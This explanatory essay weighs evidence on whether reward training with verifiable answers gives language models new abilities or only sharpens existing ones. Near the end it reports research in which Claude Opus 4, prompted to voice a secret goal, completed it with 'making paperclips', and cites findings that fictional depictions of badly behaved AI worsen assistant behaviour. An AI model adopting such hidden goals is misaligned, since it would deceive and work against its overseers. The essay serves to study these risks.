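Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 89 Elo points below a program that searched with 176 graphics processors, so it would win about 37% of their games. This was partly due to a better network design, but the network had also learned much of what the search had found during training. Searching during play still added 2,130 points, so the network alone would beat the full program only about once in 200,000 games.

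The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat the program that used it within 24 hours of starting to train. The researchers warn that human data may impose a ceiling on systems trained to copy it. This ceiling need not apply to a system that starts from human data and then learns from another source. AlphaGo Master was trained this way and beat the strongest professionals 60–0.

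### Rewarding a language model for right answers

Developers now train language models in a related way on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the right answers more probable. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, the basic method doesn't use search to find better answers than the model's own. GRPO, a common version, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts gets at least one right answer in only 0.8% of groups of eight.

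An idealized calculation shows the same dependence on what the model can already do. Suppose a developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If the chance of a right answer was p before training, the best possible result p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the factor e^(1/β) is 1,000, a 1% chance of success becomes 91%, a one-in-a-million chance becomes 0.1%, and a zero chance stays at zero.

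Real training can depart from this ideal, because changing a network's parameters to improve one answer also changes its answers to other problems. The model may then solve problems it never solved before, or fail at some it could previously solve.

### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is the coverage that Brown and colleagues measured, and the researchers estimate it for each problem from n samples, of which c are right:

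$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 256 samples are right, for example, pass@128 is 75%.

The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

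A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once. The reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

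AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The programming tests are much harder to pass by guessing.

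Their detailed results show a smaller difference than the headline suggests. The table follows a 7-billion-parameter model during training on 2,000 mathematics problems.

| Stage of training | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
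| 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the score for a single attempt but hardly changed the score for 256 attempts. After that, the model improved mostly on the training problems and could no longer solve some problems not used in training that it had been able to solve before. It seems to have been trained too long on the same problems. The researchers also compared six training algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of them slightly beat the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test.

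### What pass@k can prove

If a base model sometimes solves a problem with valid reasoning, reward training didn't create the ability to solve it. But 256 failed attempts in a row don't show that the model lacks the ability, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 times in 77% of cases. To be 95% sure that the chance is below one in a million, an experimenter would need about 3 million attempts without a success.

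The average can also fall while a model gains ability. If training brings five new problems within reach and puts ten old ones out of reach, pass@256 goes down. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes this pattern. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. Most of these gains came early, while losses kept accumulating and lowered the average. When training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. (A method that penalizes wrong answers can learn from such problems even with no right answer to reward.)

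Yue and colleagues also tested how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model, and found that it was low. However, they tested only two problems, and perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model would write once in a million times. That step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%, so low perplexity doesn't rule out a new insight.

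### New solutions from familiar steps

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 97% per step, the model solves the problem about 40% of the time. The base model could already do each step more often than not, but a realistic number of samples from it would not have produced the solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument about reward training and concludes that models can gain new composite abilities by getting better at the separate steps.

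A model may be able to perform each step of a task but fail to combine them. Abreu and colleagues, for example, found that their model failed to combine facts it had learned. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore examines both whether the base model can perform the individual steps and whether it ever writes a complete solution. In experiments on synthetic tasks, reward training improved only models that already succeeded occasionally. Models that could perform the steps but never combined them successfully made large gains from reward training after they received examples of how to combine the steps.

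This fits a theoretical result discussed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that reward training in many cases needs a base model that already gives good answers enough probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that training can create abilities, but attributes this to search, interaction or new information that lets the model reach answers it couldn't reach before. AlphaGo Zero is a good example, since its search found better moves for it to learn from, while reward alone would have taught it only which games it won.

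Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reward training changes a network's parameters along nearly straight lines, and interprets this as support for the view that such training mainly strengthens existing patterns. It also notes that majority votes among a model's answers often match the best results of reward training. If so, some of the benefit may come from the same denoising that let ChessFormer outplay weak players.

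By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in reward training but a significant one by the end. The paper concludes that training built new reasoning behaviour. Neither result settles the matter. A straight path through the parameters can still lead to a new ability, and a feature may be inactive early on because the model rarely writes the kind of text that activates it.

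Marks and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their earlier training data. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues say that some AI developers commonly think post-training only draws out existing abilities, but that the extent to which this is true is very poorly understood.

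### Two views on the limits of imitation

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Their reason is that new theorems and scientific discoveries lie outside what people have written. They add that using human approval as the reward also limits a system, because it can't learn a better strategy if the people judging it don't recognize that strategy as better. They want rewards to come from results, such as a measured change in a patient's health or the strength of a new material.

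Silver and Sutton make a historical argument similar to the one for vintage language models. A system trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained to reason like people 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. To get past such ideas, people had to make predictions and test them against the world. Without similar tests, they say, an AI system will become an "echo chamber" of human knowledge.

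Their main example in mathematics is AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Like AlphaGo Master, it started from human data, so it supports adding experience to imitation but doesn't show that a system can do without imitation. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investors Huang and Lin write that Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to try doing without it.

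In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that when a current language model does something skilful, "99%" of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to write a difficult proof at each stage of its training. The last column converts his guesses into bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain |
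|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 bits |
| After reward for checked answers | 30% | 4.9 bits |

By these numbers, prediction supplies about 95% of the bits. But many of those bits go into writing grammatical English and sensible notation, which every text needs. If the chance of sampling the proof after learning to predict text were one in a trillion instead of 0.1%, prediction would still supply 77% of the bits, but in practice nobody could get the proof by sampling. Prediction's large share of the bits therefore doesn't show that human authors set the limit on what a trained model can do.

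Byrnes cares about the source of a model's skill because it affects how the model is likely to behave. A skill copied from people tends to come with human habits and motives. When a skill comes from reward, the model takes a step because it serves a plan that reward has favoured, and a decent person may not follow that plan. He expects language models to become more dangerous if developers greatly increase reward training, and acknowledges that his 99% figure might then no longer hold. This resembles the worry about unintended optimization, except that the search for high-scoring behaviour comes from reward instead of from a description of a brilliant author.

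### The character behind the answers

An assistant may gain skills from reward training and still have a character that comes from the text it learned to predict. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to write many characters during prediction, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would.

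They also describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training therefore appears to have moved the models towards a kind of character the base models already represented.

Marks and colleagues distinguish a character's intentions from the author's ability to carry them out, and attribute some of the Assistant's strange mistakes to the underlying model's limits. So if reward training makes the underlying model better at mathematics, the Assistant can also improve at it without a change in character.

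The character can also affect what the model writes as other authors. In one experiment, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message ended just before the result, and the researchers had the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability in most versions of the test. A post-trained model's preferences can therefore influence what it predicts someone else will write, so it is poorly suited to testing author conditioning.

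### When the ablest author is an AI

As AI systems improve, their writing enters the text that developers use to train later models. The best author in the data may then be an AI system, in which case the limit on what pure imitation can achieve rises with that system's ability.

Yue and colleagues tested a direct form of this, called distillation, in which a model learns to predict a stronger model's written reasoning. They compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by ordinary imitation on text from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The distilled version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested, which they take as evidence that it had learned new patterns of reasoning.

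This also changes how useful a claim of authorship is as evidence. Suppose a corpus contains 100 mathematical documents headed "by an advanced AI": 60 are fiction, 30 are failed attempts by old chatbots and 10 are checked proofs. Given the heading, a predictor should assign a 10% probability to a checked proof. If a laboratory then publishes 700 checked proofs under the same heading, about as many as OpenAI released in October, the probability rises to 89%. The heading would then be useful evidence, much as the trivia site's web address was for Gao and colleagues.

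Training on AI-written text can make later models more capable only if something selects the good text. A model trained on a random sample of its own answers learns to predict answers of the same average quality. If a proof checker first removes the wrong answers, the next model learns to predict an author who is always right on those problems. This is AlphaGo Zero's cycle spread over several generations of models, and it needs a checker as AlphaGo Zero needed the rules of Go. In fields without a checker, people may mostly publish and copy the AI text that sounds convincing, whether or not it is correct.

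The new examples also carry the same label, "AI", as the machines in a century of science fiction. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely unlikely that this answer came from the model's post-training. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the training data made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. A model prompted for text by an advanced AI could therefore base the mathematics on what real systems have written but take the author's motives from fiction.
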